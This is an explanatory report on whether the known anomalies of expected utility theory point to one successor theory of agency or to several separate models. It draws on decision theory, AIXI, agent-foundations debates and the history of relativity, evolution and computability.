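# Do the anomalies of expected utility maximisation point to a successor theory of agency or to several separate models?

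## Expected utility maximisation and what it assumes

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anyone or anything that weighs options and acts on them, should choose when it is uncertain what will follow. Its standard theory is expected utility (EU) maximisation. An EU maximiser assigns each possible outcome a number, called a utility, for how good it considers that outcome. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Economists use this theory to explain the demand for insurance, and some AI researchers have based their definition of an ideal learning machine on it. The theory also fails or gives no answer in some well-known cases. Researchers disagree about whether these failures point to a better theory of agency that nobody has found yet, or show that agency needs several models,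 each suited to a different job.

### A decision in numbers

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, takes the choice between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. The boat may or may not be seaworthy, and she gives each possibility a probability of 50%. A year on a sound boat has a utility of 200, a year on a storm-damaged one 20, and a year at home 100 whatever the state of the boat. The expected utility of sailing is then 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against 100 for staying, and an EU maximiser sails. The margin is thin. With the same utilities, staying at home wins as soon as the probability of a sound boat drops below 4/9, or about 44%. In general, if option $A_i$ leads to outcome $O_{ij}$ when the world is in state $S_j$,

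$$EU(A_i) = \sum_j p(S_j)\,u(O_{ij})$$

and the agent should choose an option for which this sum is as large as possible.

The earliest version of the rule, in the letters of Pascal and Fermat in 1654, used money instead of utility. Nicolas Bernoulli found a game for which this rule fails. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tails. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite, yet most people would pay only a small sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer proposed replacing money with utility, since an extra dollar seems to matter less to people who already have many.

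Utility then needs its own measure, and lotteries provide one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, and she finds a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok for certain, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has a utility of 4 and her choices stay the same. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, so nobody can compare one traveller's utilities with another's, or add them together, without some further assumption.

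### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The holiday measurement assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern provided a basis for this assumption in 1944. They started with only an agent's preferences between lotteries whose probabilities it knows, and set out four axioms for those preferences.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
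- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B stands between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a preference between A and B stays the same when one mixes both, in the same proportion, with a third lottery C.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

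Some of the axioms are easier to defend than others. Philosophers often defend transitivity with a money pump, a series of trades that an agent with cyclical preferences would accept one by one and end up poorer. Continuity looks doubtful to people who say they would never risk death for $10, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Independence is attractive in the abstract, but many people violate it in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Many philosophers reject completeness as a requirement of rationality because they think rationality constrains the comparisons an agent makes but does not require the agent to compare every pair of options.

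The theorem doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything, or that it ought to want one outcome more than another. Philosophers disagree about what a utility is. Thoma distinguishes realists, who think it is a psychological quantity such as strength of desire, from constructivists, who think it is a convenient summary of preferences. For a constructivist, an agent that breaks an axiom has no utilities, so anyone who wants to give up an axiom and keep the utilities must side with the realists or prove a new theorem. The theorem also assumes that the agent treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as identical to the simple lottery that gives each final prize the same overall probability, which amounts to assuming that it does the arithmetic without error or effort.

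### Savage's derivation of probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived them from preferences too. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Savage defined "more likely than" through preferences between bets. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails thinks heads more likely, provided that the prize is worth the same to her either way. His axioms keep these comparisons consistent. The agent must bet on the same event whatever the size of the prize, and the value of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs. Under the sure-thing principle, his counterpart of independence, states in which two acts have the same outcome must not affect which act the agent prefers. Another axiom ensures that the agent can divide events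 as finely as it likes, for instance by imagining more and more coin tosses, so that the comparisons determine exact probabilities. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey all his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with a single probability function and a utility function that is again unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Savage's result requires strong assumptions. His agent must rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day. The sure-thing principle is also only plausible if the agent's choice does not change how probable the states are. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use the length of her life as a state, because quitting affects it. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids both problems by using probabilities conditional on the act. However, preferences in his theory no longer determine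 a single probability function, and the agent has to assign probabilities to its own acts as an outside observer would.

### Three uses of one theory

Some people use EU maximisation as a standard for ideal agents, holding that a perfectly rational agent would have preferences that satisfy the axioms. Economists and psychologists use it as a description, to predict and explain what real people do. It can also serve as a design, a procedure that a builder puts into a machine or that a person follows step by step. Thoma makes a similar distinction for human beings and points out that the theory could be a good standard but a bad guide if most people estimate expected utilities poorly and do better with simple rules of thumb.

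The theory can therefore fail in one use without failing in another. If people make Allais's choices, the theory is wrong as a description of those people. Decision theorists dispute whether those people are reasoning badly, and so whether the theory is also wrong as a standard. The amount of computation the theory requires is mainly a problem for its use as a design. Savage used the term "grand world" for a decision problem that includes every eventuality relevant to the agent; real agents solve coarse "small world" versions of it. The philosopher James Joyce holds that using a small world is rational to the extent that the agent has good reason to expect the same answer from the grand one. Thoma replies that an agent might sensibly settle for a small world even when it expects a somewhat different answer, because doing so saves time and effort. On her view, an agent can follow a good procedure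 that it knows departs from the standard, without any axiom being at fault. A critic can still question the value of a standard that no agent could meet.

Redescribing outcomes makes it harder to say when the theory has failed. Someone who prefers b to a, c to b and a to c violates transitivity, but the violation disappears if "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" count as different outcomes. If outcomes can always be redescribed this way, the axioms exclude nothing. John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as distinct only where it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other. This seems reasonable, but it requires a judgement about what an agent may care about, which the axioms do not supply. Every claim that someone's preferences refute the theory depends on such a judgement.

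### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an optimal general learner. AIXI interacts with an unknown environment in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$, and this goes on until the last cycle, $m$. Its hypotheses about the environment are computer programs, all of them, and a shorter program starts with more weight: one that is ten bits longer than another begins with about a thousandth of its weight. Programs whose output contradicts what AIXI has seen drop out. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the whole agent into one line. Write $e_t$ for the observation and reward of cycle $t$ taken together, and $1{:}m$ for the run of cycles from the first to the last. The line then becomes

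$$a_k = \underset{a_k}{\arg\max}\,\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\,\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum in the formula runs over every program $q$ that outputs exactly the given sequence of observations and rewards when a universal computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions. Each program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and the total serves as the probability of that sequence. The large bracket contains the reward still to come, which serves as the utility. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will choose each later action based on what it has observed by then.

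Hutter argues that AIXI completes the EU principle, which does not specify the probabilities an agent should start from. AIXI's formula fixes them only once a computer $U$ is chosen, because $U$ determines how long each program is and therefore its starting weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that for some starting weights AIXI never comes to act optimally, and can stick forever to a policy that earns a tolerable reward even where a better one exists.

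AIXI is also optimal in a narrower sense than the word suggests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI maximises expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Those weights are AIXI's own prior, so it is optimal on a measure defined by the assumptions it starts with. No one can run AIXI, because it is only limit-computable. A program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but the program has no way to confirm that it has settled.

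AIXI is the most general EU agent yet defined, except that the standard version can only pursue a reward that arrives from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend it to a wide class of utility functions over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. This raises a question that could be left open in the standard version, which is how to interpret programs that predict a finite stretch of the future and then stop producing output. The missing output can be treated as a chance that the agent dies, in which case the agent needs a utility for dying at that point. It can equally be treated as ignorance of what comes next, but then a single probability distribution no longer describes the agent's beliefs.

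### Six idealisations

Real agents, human or artificial, depart from expected utility maximisation in at least six ways. The standard form of the theory, of which AIXI is the most explicit case, makes the following assumptions.

- Logical omniscience: the agent is certain of every logical consequence of what it believes, so no theorem can surprise it.
- Free computation: finding the best option uses up no time, memory or energy that the agent could have spent on something else.
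- An agent outside its world: observations come in and actions go out across a fixed boundary, and nothing in the world can inspect, copy or alter the agent's reasoning.
- Realisability: the true description of the world is among the hypotheses that the agent considers.
- Complete preferences: the agent can rank any two options, however different they are in kind.
- A single set of goals: one utility function covers the whole agent, which has no parts that want different things.

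Philosophers tend to use a different list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) names four major challenges: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. The lists overlap. Incommensurable goods give reason to doubt completeness, and Wyeth and Hutter note that some advocates of imprecise probability want it because realisability fails. Risk aversion like that in Allais's choices counts against independence. Infinite value is a difficulty even for an agent that meets all six conditions.

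### Kuhn's vocabulary

Researchers who argue about these failures borrow their terms from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm in the broad sense is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, values, instruments and techniques. In the narrow sense, it is a single admired solution that others use as a model. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem plausibly qualifies in the narrow sense, since Savage relied on it to finish his proof and later theorists kept proving results of the same form.

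For Kuhn, an anomaly is a particularly troublesome puzzle that the paradigm fails to solve. Scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away for as long as they can. When enough serious ones accumulate, the community loses confidence in the paradigm, and a revolution follows if a rival takes over. The rival has to solve most of the anomalies and keep much of its predecessor's problem-solving power.

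Kuhn was writing about the natural sciences, where an anomaly is usually an observation that a theory persistently fails to explain. Observations can't contradict a standard of rationality in that way, so an anomaly of EU maximisation has to mean something wider, namely a case that the theory should cover but where it gives a wrong answer, makes an impossible demand or gives no answer. Kuhn also held that there are no rules for deciding how much a given anomaly matters. This applies to the dispute that began in 2026 with *We are confused about agency*, a post about the research culture of agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are). Both sides accept that EU maximisation has flaws, but they disagree about whether the flaws are clues to a successor theory.

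## The two views and what would tell them apart

The disagreement is mostly about bounded agents, meaning agents with limited time, memory or computing power. On the successor view, one better theory would include EU maximisation as a special or limiting case. On the separate-models view, there would be several models that share some principles but have no single theory behind them. People stated both views most directly in the comments under *We are confused about agency*, though they had also argued about this in 2018.

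### The 2026 exchange

Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote the post to object to the phrase "we are confused about agency", which people in agent foundations often use. He took it to mean that everybody is confused and that nobody even has the right concepts to start from, and he was about 65% confident that this is wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory all have formal accounts of agency, and these accounts share powerful ideas such as probability. He thought that someone who studied all of them could already explain most of the concepts the subject needs. Agency might then be complicated, as life is, but not mysterious. He advised researchers to work on specific gaps that matter for AI safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

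Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that Wyeth had misdescribed the claim. Ngo argued that the field does have a paradigm, EU maximisation, and that its anomalies and limitations suggest a much better one exists. He said researchers should start from the clearest anomalies, whether or not these bear on a practical problem, because they are the best clues to the new paradigm.

Wyeth answered that EU maximisation works quite well for ideal agents and that he saw no prior reason to expect "an elegant grand unified theory for bounded rationality". He expected that some general principles would hold everywhere and that researchers would find some connections. He thought it unclear whether the process of finding them has an end, or whether AI safety needs to reach it. Ngo accepted that his advice relies on there being a clean new paradigm for bounded agents, which he had not previously seen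 as their main point of disagreement.

Another commenter gave a reason to expect a successor theory. In their experience, flaws in a theory usually mean that a better one exists, and the better one reproduces the old one wherever the old one worked. A theory of agents with some bound *b* on their resources should therefore turn into a theory of unbounded agents as *b* grows. Wyeth pointed out that a clean theory of bounded agency must have this limit if it exists, but that this doesn't show that one exists. The commenter replied that the remark was never meant as a proof, and that the two of them disagreed about the prior probability of an elegant theory outside physics.

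Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on AI alignment, took a position between them. He was fairly confident that everyone is confused about agency, but he agreed with Wyeth that bounded rationality will have no elegant and complete theory. He didn't think this settled much. A laptop's operating system can't be simple, because it has to deal with a keyboard, a screen, wifi and several kinds of memory. But programmers write it in layers and rely on a few powerful algorithmic ideas, and anyone who knows these understands the system far better than someone who sees only the machine code. A subject can keep a lot of irreducible detail and still allow what he called "a major compression of the important elements". Wyeth thought one person could build a unified picture that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or slightly worse. Benson-Tilsen called this a low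 bar and wondered whether they disagreed about it at all.

So there is no sharp line between the two views, and much depends on what a theory of agency has to cover. Wyeth doubted that any finite set of concepts would be enough, because agents invent theories and so a theory of agents always has more to cover. Benson-Tilsen proposed a narrower core of whatever minds converge on over time, whatever determines their ultimate effects, and whatever survives when a mind modifies itself. Without a boundary like this, a critic can always name an aspect of agency that a proposed theory leaves out.

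### Momentum or fitness

Ngo was on the sceptical side in the earlier round. He introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate. The phrase describes a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write down a simple formula for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. People who think intelligence is like momentum find it natural to look for an ideal decision theory, or for the one correct degree of belief that a reasoner with limited computing power should have.

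Ngo leaned towards the fitness view, mainly because intelligence is messy wherever people have studied it, in humans, animals and neural networks. He admitted that human minds, though messy, handle many tasks they did not evolve for, which supports the other view. But an animal can also thrive in a new environment, and that doesn't make its fitness any easier to formalise.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, rejected the contrast. She pointed out that fitness can be usefully defined as an expected number of descendants, and that biologists study it with mathematical models even though real organisms are complicated. She compared a particular brain to the coastline of Africa, for which nobody expects a simple equation because Africa is one arbitrary continent among many. It is much more reasonable to hope for a fairly simple theory of which coastlines a planet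 can have, and she wanted a theory of that kind for the whole space of possible minds. She expected it to be simple because she considered rationality even more fundamental than physics, as people need it to work out which physical theory to believe.

Another commenter objected with the example of matrix multiplication. The ordinary method takes about $n^3$ steps for two $n \times n$ matrices. Cleverer methods need about $n^{2.8}$ or $n^{2.4}$, but they get more complicated as they get faster. If reasoning is like this, the best algorithms for bounded agents may have no short description. Kosoy thought it likely that either an understandable algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best possible exponent, or the algorithms grow more complicated without limit and mathematicians can prove that they do. There would be a theory in both cases. She had no proof of this, but her answer distinguishes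 a simple theory of bounded agents from a simple bounded agent. The theory could exist even if the agents were complicated, so messy brains are weaker evidence against a successor theory than Ngo's argument requires.

Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, placed himself closer to the fitness side but thought the choice mattered little. Evolutionary theory explains a great deal using fitness, even though the concept is messy, and he wanted a similar theory of rational agency. He also denied that his field is mainly about perfect rationality. He said it inherited the idea of a perfect agent from Bayesian decision theory and has been trying to take that idea apart and fit it into the physical world.

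The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different doubt, which *Something like realism about rationality* sets out. He argued that engineers can build several layers of abstraction only on very precise theories. Real AI systems would sit several layers above any theory of rationality, and such theories may always be too imprecise to support them. A successor theory could therefore exist and be of little use to engineers. Equally, a loose collection of models could be very useful.

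Ngo's position has since partly changed. In a later reply to Demski, he distinguished the claim that intelligence works in a lawlike way from the claim that perfect rationality, the limit of ever greater intelligence, is a coherent idea. He compared this limit to "perfect fitness", which makes no sense even to someone who knows evolutionary theory. By 2026 he expected a much better paradigm for agency. He has distrusted the ideal agent as a guide to real ones throughout. In 2018 he also had doubts about formalising intelligence in general, but by 2026 his distrust of the ideal agent had become a reason to look for a different theory.

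### Agency and the modeller's frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) question whether "agency" refers to one definite property. They start from a common definition with four conditions and argue that an observer has to make an arbitrary choice to apply any of them.

- Boundary: a researcher studying a learning program can draw the line around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and the program's optimal policy can change with the line.
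- Source of action: in a causal model, whether a system originates its own actions depends on which variables the modeller included.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can pass for one whose goal is 20°, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all.
- Adaptation: a fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and is not if only a change of rule counts.

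They call the full set of choices a reference frame. The trouble with goals resembles the trouble with redescribed outcomes in EU theory.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, arrives at a similar position by comparing scientific fields. The title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people attribute beliefs and goals to a system because this helps them predict it. For Hallgren, such attributions are a form of compression, and a good model includes only those features of an agent that earn their place by improving predictions. His first example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist models the density $\rho_i$ of its living material in each segment $i$ of its network of tubes:

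$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \alpha\,(\rho_i^{*} - \rho_i) + \beta \sum_{j \in N(i)} (\rho_j - \rho_i)$$

The first term pulls the segment towards a target density $\rho_i^{*}$, which depends on nearby nutrients. The second evens out the density between the segment and its neighbours $N(i)$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two effects. The model includes no planning and no memory beyond the present state. A developmental biologist treats regions of the organism as small cooperating agents, and expects the organism to cope with disturbances that simple feedback would not handle. A computer scientist sees a distributed search algorithm, and a cognitive scientist will probably deny that the slime mould is an agent. Hallgren holds that each approach predicts well in some contexts, though his example includes no experiment comparing all four. He doesn't try to unify them.

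He also lists which features models need in six fields, as an illustrative summary of their literatures. These needs vary, as the separate-models view predicts. Models in cognitive science need elaborate memory, while those in control theory need almost none. Models in behavioural economics need strategic reasoning, while simple reactive rules are often enough in evolutionary biology. But models in all six fields need goals and limits on computation, so someone looking for a successor theory could reasonably start with those shared features.

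In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that attempts to measure it show only how well a formal model fits a system. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses one utility-based concept of agency but allows that different fields may require different ones. A related argument is that agency is not a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is divided independently of human interests. On this view, agency is what Derek Parfit took personal identity to be, a handy summary of other facts that works in familiar cases but can mislead in strange ones.

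None of this rules out a successor theory. Even if a thermostat is an agent under one reasonable frame and not under another, some frames may still be better than others. A commenter under *We are confused about agency* argued that the separation between an agent and its surroundings exists only in people's descriptions. Another replied that far more information flows within a brain than between two people exchanging comments, and that any sufficiently detailed description has to include this difference. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive power as one possible criterion.

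General results are also possible when agency depends on the observer. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), the observer decides to treat a machine as an agent and specifies which states count as good for it. Another observer might attribute different beliefs and norms to the same machine, but the paper still proves a general theorem about systems viewed in this way.

What counts as an agent is a separate question from how an agent with given beliefs, goals and resources should choose. EU maximisation addresses only the second question. Wyeth calls agents "an empirical cluster" with no sharp natural definition and doesn't think AI safety needs one. A supporter of the successor view could agree with him and still expect one theory of how bounded agents should choose.

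### Why the anomalies settle little

No real agent is logically omniscient or thinks for free, so EU maximisation would run into anomalies whether or not a better theory existed. Suppose that someone gives a successor theory a probability of 0.30 before looking at the anomalies. Suppose also that anomalies are certain if a successor exists and 95% likely if none does. These numbers are only illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a successor given the anomalies is

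$$\frac{0.30 \times 1}{0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.30}{0.965} \approx 0.31$$

The anomalies have moved the estimate by one percentage point. Adding more anomalies doesn't move it much further. If seven anomalies each had these likelihoods and were independent, the estimate would rise to 0.38. Even that is too high, because several of them result from an agent's limited resources and so aren't independent.

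The result depends most on the 95% figure. Someone who thinks a theory with no better replacement would have shown anomalies only half the time gets a probability of 0.46. That assumption is hard to defend for agency, because real agents have the same limits whichever theories are available. The claim that flawed theories usually have better successors is better understood as a reason for a higher prior. The strength of that reason depends on how closely agency resembles the subjects where flawed theories have been replaced by better ones.

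The results of attempts to repair the theory could be much more informative. Suppose a single repair resolved several unrelated anomalies, and that this had a 60% chance of happening if a successor exists and a 10% chance if none does. Such a repair would raise the probability that a successor exists from the same prior of 0.30 to 0.72.

### Five tests

If there is a successor, repairs for different anomalies are partial views of the same theory, and they should fit together better as researchers improve them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a similar hope from Richard Sutton, a founder of that field, who in 2022 proposed a "quest for a common model of the intelligent decision maker". On the separate-models view, most repairs will stay local, each with its own assumptions, and the best choice among them will depend on what the model is for. In the series of posts *Meta-theory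 of rationality*, Wyeth asks when a theory is useful for building agents, for describing them or for becoming a better one, and how far the answers should be connected. If they are only loosely connected, there may be no reason to seek a single theory.

Five tests follow from these expectations.

- The limit test: does the repaired theory give back EU maximisation when one removes the limitation it deals with? A theory of agents that pay for their thinking should recommend the option with the highest expected utility once thinking is free.
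- The shared-repair test: does a repair for one anomaly also resolve another without new assumptions?
- The agreement test: do repairs that start from different places arrive at equivalent theories? Agreement means less when one theory borrows from the other. Savage and von Neumann and Morgenstern reached the same rule, but Savage used their theorem on the way.
- The robustness test: do the theory's results survive changes in its arbitrary technical choices? AIXI does poorly here because so much depends on the choice of universal computer.
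- The prediction test: does the theory predict something about agents that the older models did not, and do observations bear it out?

The limit test is a slightly stricter version of one from the 2026 exchange. The commenter asked only for some theory of unbounded agents in the limit, and Ngo, who rejects EU maximisation more broadly, might not want that theory to be EU maximisation. This report adds the other four tests, which apply ordinary standards for judging scientific theories to what the two sides expect.

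| Test | Result expected on the successor view | Result expected on the separate-models view |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Every sound repair passes | Many repairs pass, each in its own way |
| Shared repair | Repairs carry over between distant anomalies | Repairs carry over only between close relatives |
| Agreement | Theories converge as they improve | Differences remain and follow the purpose of each model |
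| Robustness | Main results hold under different technical choices | Results often depend on choices that each application must make |
| Prediction | One theory makes new predictions about many kinds of agents | Models predict well, each within its own area |

A single success is weak evidence for a successor theory, because Wyeth also expects some connections. It would be unsurprising if a repair for uncertainty about mathematics also worked for uncertainty about physical constants. If the same repair also explained how an agent's conflicting parts reach a decision, that would be much stronger evidence. The prediction test applies most directly to theories that describe real agents. A failed prediction counts against a standard of rationality only if the standard was also meant to describe real agents.

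### Why one limit is not enough

A successor must, by definition, pass the limit test, so a theory that still departs from EU maximisation when all the idealisations hold is a rival. Such a theory might be right, but defending it would require an argument against the axioms themselves.

It is much easier for a theory to recover expected utility (EU) maximisation as a limiting case than to be right. For example, a theory could say that agents with less than a certain amount of memory choose at random and all others maximise expected utility. This theory reduces to EU maximisation as memory grows, but it explains nothing about bounded agents. Infinitely many theories share the same limit, so we can't use the limit to choose among them.

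Several unrelated models can also each pass this test. One might describe agents whose computation uses up resources, and reduce to EU maximisation when it uses none. Another might describe agents with incomplete preferences, and reduce to EU maximisation when they can rank every pair of options. Neither model has to work for an agent with both limitations, which is what the separate-models view predicts. To count in favour of a successor, a theory would also have to handle agents with several limitations at once, so the shared-repair test carries more weight.

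The separate-models view is hard to refute because it is compatible with a lot of partial unification. If researchers unify three anomalies, its supporters can say they expected some connections and point to the anomalies that remain. Only a theory that covered nearly all of the anomalies would clearly refute the view, and people would first have to agree on what agency includes. They would also have to agree on what makes something a single theory, since several unrelated models can be grouped under one name.

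The several-models view is just as hard to prove. A long failure to find a successor may mean that none exists, or that nobody has had the right idea. A proof would have to define precisely which kinds of theory are acceptable and what they must achieve, then show that no such theory can meet all the requirements. Wyeth says that intuitions and models from theoretical computer science suggest to him that bounded rationality has no elegant complete theory, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. An actual successor theory could establish the successor view, but as long as its supporters predict only that someone will eventually find one, no failure to do so can decisively refute it.

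## How anomalies were settled in other sciences

Nobody can yet prove either view, so people on both sides argue from the history of other subjects. Ngo compared agent foundations to physics just before Einstein, and Wyeth compared agency to biological life. Two other cases are also relevant. In the theory of computation, three definitions that looked quite different turned out to be equivalent. In nuclear physics, two models with conflicting assumptions have both stayed in use for more than seventy years.

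### Special relativity

In Newton's physics, speeds add. Someone walking forward at 1 metre a second in a train moving at 30 metres a second moves at 31 relative to the ground. By the same reasoning, observers moving relative to one another should measure different speeds for the same beam of light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the speed of light along the Earth's direction of motion and across it, and did not find the difference they expected. In 1905 Einstein assumed that the laws of physics and the speed of light $c$ are the same for every observer in steady motion, and worked out what else had to change.

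One thing that has to change is time. Imagine a clock in which a flash of light bounces between two mirrors. Someone who sees this clock fly past at speed $v$, at right angles to the line between the mirrors, sees the light follow a longer, zigzag path. The light still travels at $c$, so by Pythagoras's theorem each round trip takes longer by the factor

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

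At 0.8 of the speed of light this factor is 1.67, so the moving clock takes 1.67 seconds to count one second. At 300 metres a second, slightly faster than an airliner, the factor differs from 1 by about 5 parts in 10 trillion. Newton's formulas are therefore almost exactly right at everyday speeds, and relativity passes the limit test. Relativity also passes harder tests, since the same factor gives the shortening of moving objects that George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had separately proposed to explain Michelson and Morley's result, and the theory predicted that mass and energy are equivalent.

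Ngo imagined someone telling physicists before Einstein that they weren't confused about space and time, because many accurate equations used both concepts, or that they should work only on confusions that mattered in practice. He thought this would have been bad advice, and that Wyeth was giving the same advice about agency. In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth answered that Einstein had started from a specific problem in the existing theory, so nobody would have told him to narrow his focus. Another commenter thought Einstein's thought experiments about synchronising clocks were hard to tell apart from a philosopher's reasoning about time. The 1905 paper gives some support to both Wyeth and this commenter. Einstein opens with an oddity in how physicists explained the current that a magnet produces in a wire, then asks what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time.

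Wyeth objected more broadly that Einstein comes to mind easily because he replaced one elegant theory with another, and that most progress outside physics doesn't look like this. The anomalies also differ. Newtonian physics made a definite prediction about light that measurements contradicted, whereas many anomalies of EU maximisation are only demands that no real agent could meet, and these settle little.

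### Biology before and after Darwin

Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) combined the idea that species descend from common ancestors with the idea that they change by natural selection. If organisms vary, pass on some of their variations, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them, the population changes over generations. Together the two ideas explain why a bat's wing has the same pattern of bones as a human hand, why island species resemble those of the nearest mainland, and why organisms suit their surroundings. Darwin had no good theory of inheritance. Genetics supplied one, and by the 1930s mathematical biologists had combined it with natural selection.

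Population genetics and population ecology shared a theory of evolution but still used different models. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) describes how the two fields developed with quite different assumptions. Population geneticists usually studied one species at a time in a constant environment, and left out the ages of its members and how crowded they were. Population ecologists studied several species in a changing environment, but treated each species as genetically uniform and so ignored evolution.

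Wyeth compares agency to life because life has common principles, common limits set by thermodynamics, and many distinct mechanisms. He also claims that the existing literature covers most of the subject. Benson-Tilsen replied that people could have said the same of biology before Darwin. After Linnaeus classified the species, a biologist might have announced that the confusion was over, with no idea what evolution would add. Even in 1900, biologists knew nothing of gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. Benson-Tilsen guessed that today's biologists are missing important concepts too.

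Wyeth suspected that the present understanding of agency is more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, though he said he didn't know enough of the history to be sure. He also thought that biology's uncertain period was short, because Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, whose explanation of adaptation was false but partly promising, was a contemporary of Darwin. But Lamarck published his main account in 1809, the year Darwin was born, so a biologist could have mistaken it for a sound theory during the half-century before Darwin published his own.

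The two men draw opposite lessons because Wyeth thinks agency research has already had its Darwin and Benson-Tilsen thinks it has not. As a way to tell, Wyeth noted that biology before Darwin had no adequate answer, even a partial one, to its central question of where species come from. Benson-Tilsen suggests that an equally central question about agency is what determines a mind's effects on the world. Wyeth doubts that this has a clean general answer, any more than the question of what determines how an embryo develops. Benson-Tilsen thinks the comparison is a bad one because an embryo is easily knocked off course and will not correct itself, while an agent can aim itself.

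### Three definitions of computation

In the 1930s, logicians wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of logic are provable. To show that none could, they needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure, and they produced several.

- Recursive functions: Kurt Gödel gave the first general definition. In Stephen Kleene's later version, one starts with trivial functions on whole numbers, such as adding one, and builds others by fixed rules. One rule defines each value of a function from the value before it, and another searches for the smallest number with a given property.
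- Lambda calculus: in Alonzo Church's system everything is a function, and to calculate is to substitute one expression into another. The number three is the operation of applying a function three times.
- Turing machines: Alan Turing imagined a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions.

The proofs that Turing machines, recursive functions and the lambda calculus are equivalent work by translating one system into another. To turn a Turing machine into a recursive function, one codes the tape, the machine's position on it and its current instruction as a single whole number. Each step of the machine then becomes an arithmetic operation that turns one number into the next. A search finds the first step at which the machine has stopped, and the output is read from the number for that step. To turn a recursive function into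 a Turing machine, one designs a machine for each basic function and for each rule that builds new functions from old ones. Kleene proved in 1936 that the lambda calculus and the recursive functions cover the same functions on whole numbers, and Turing connected his machines to the lambda calculus in 1937.

Of the four cases, this one passes the agreement test most clearly. Turing developed his definition without knowing of Church's work, which makes the agreement more impressive. Nobody can prove that these definitions capture the informal idea of a mechanical procedure, but their agreement is a main reason people believe they do.

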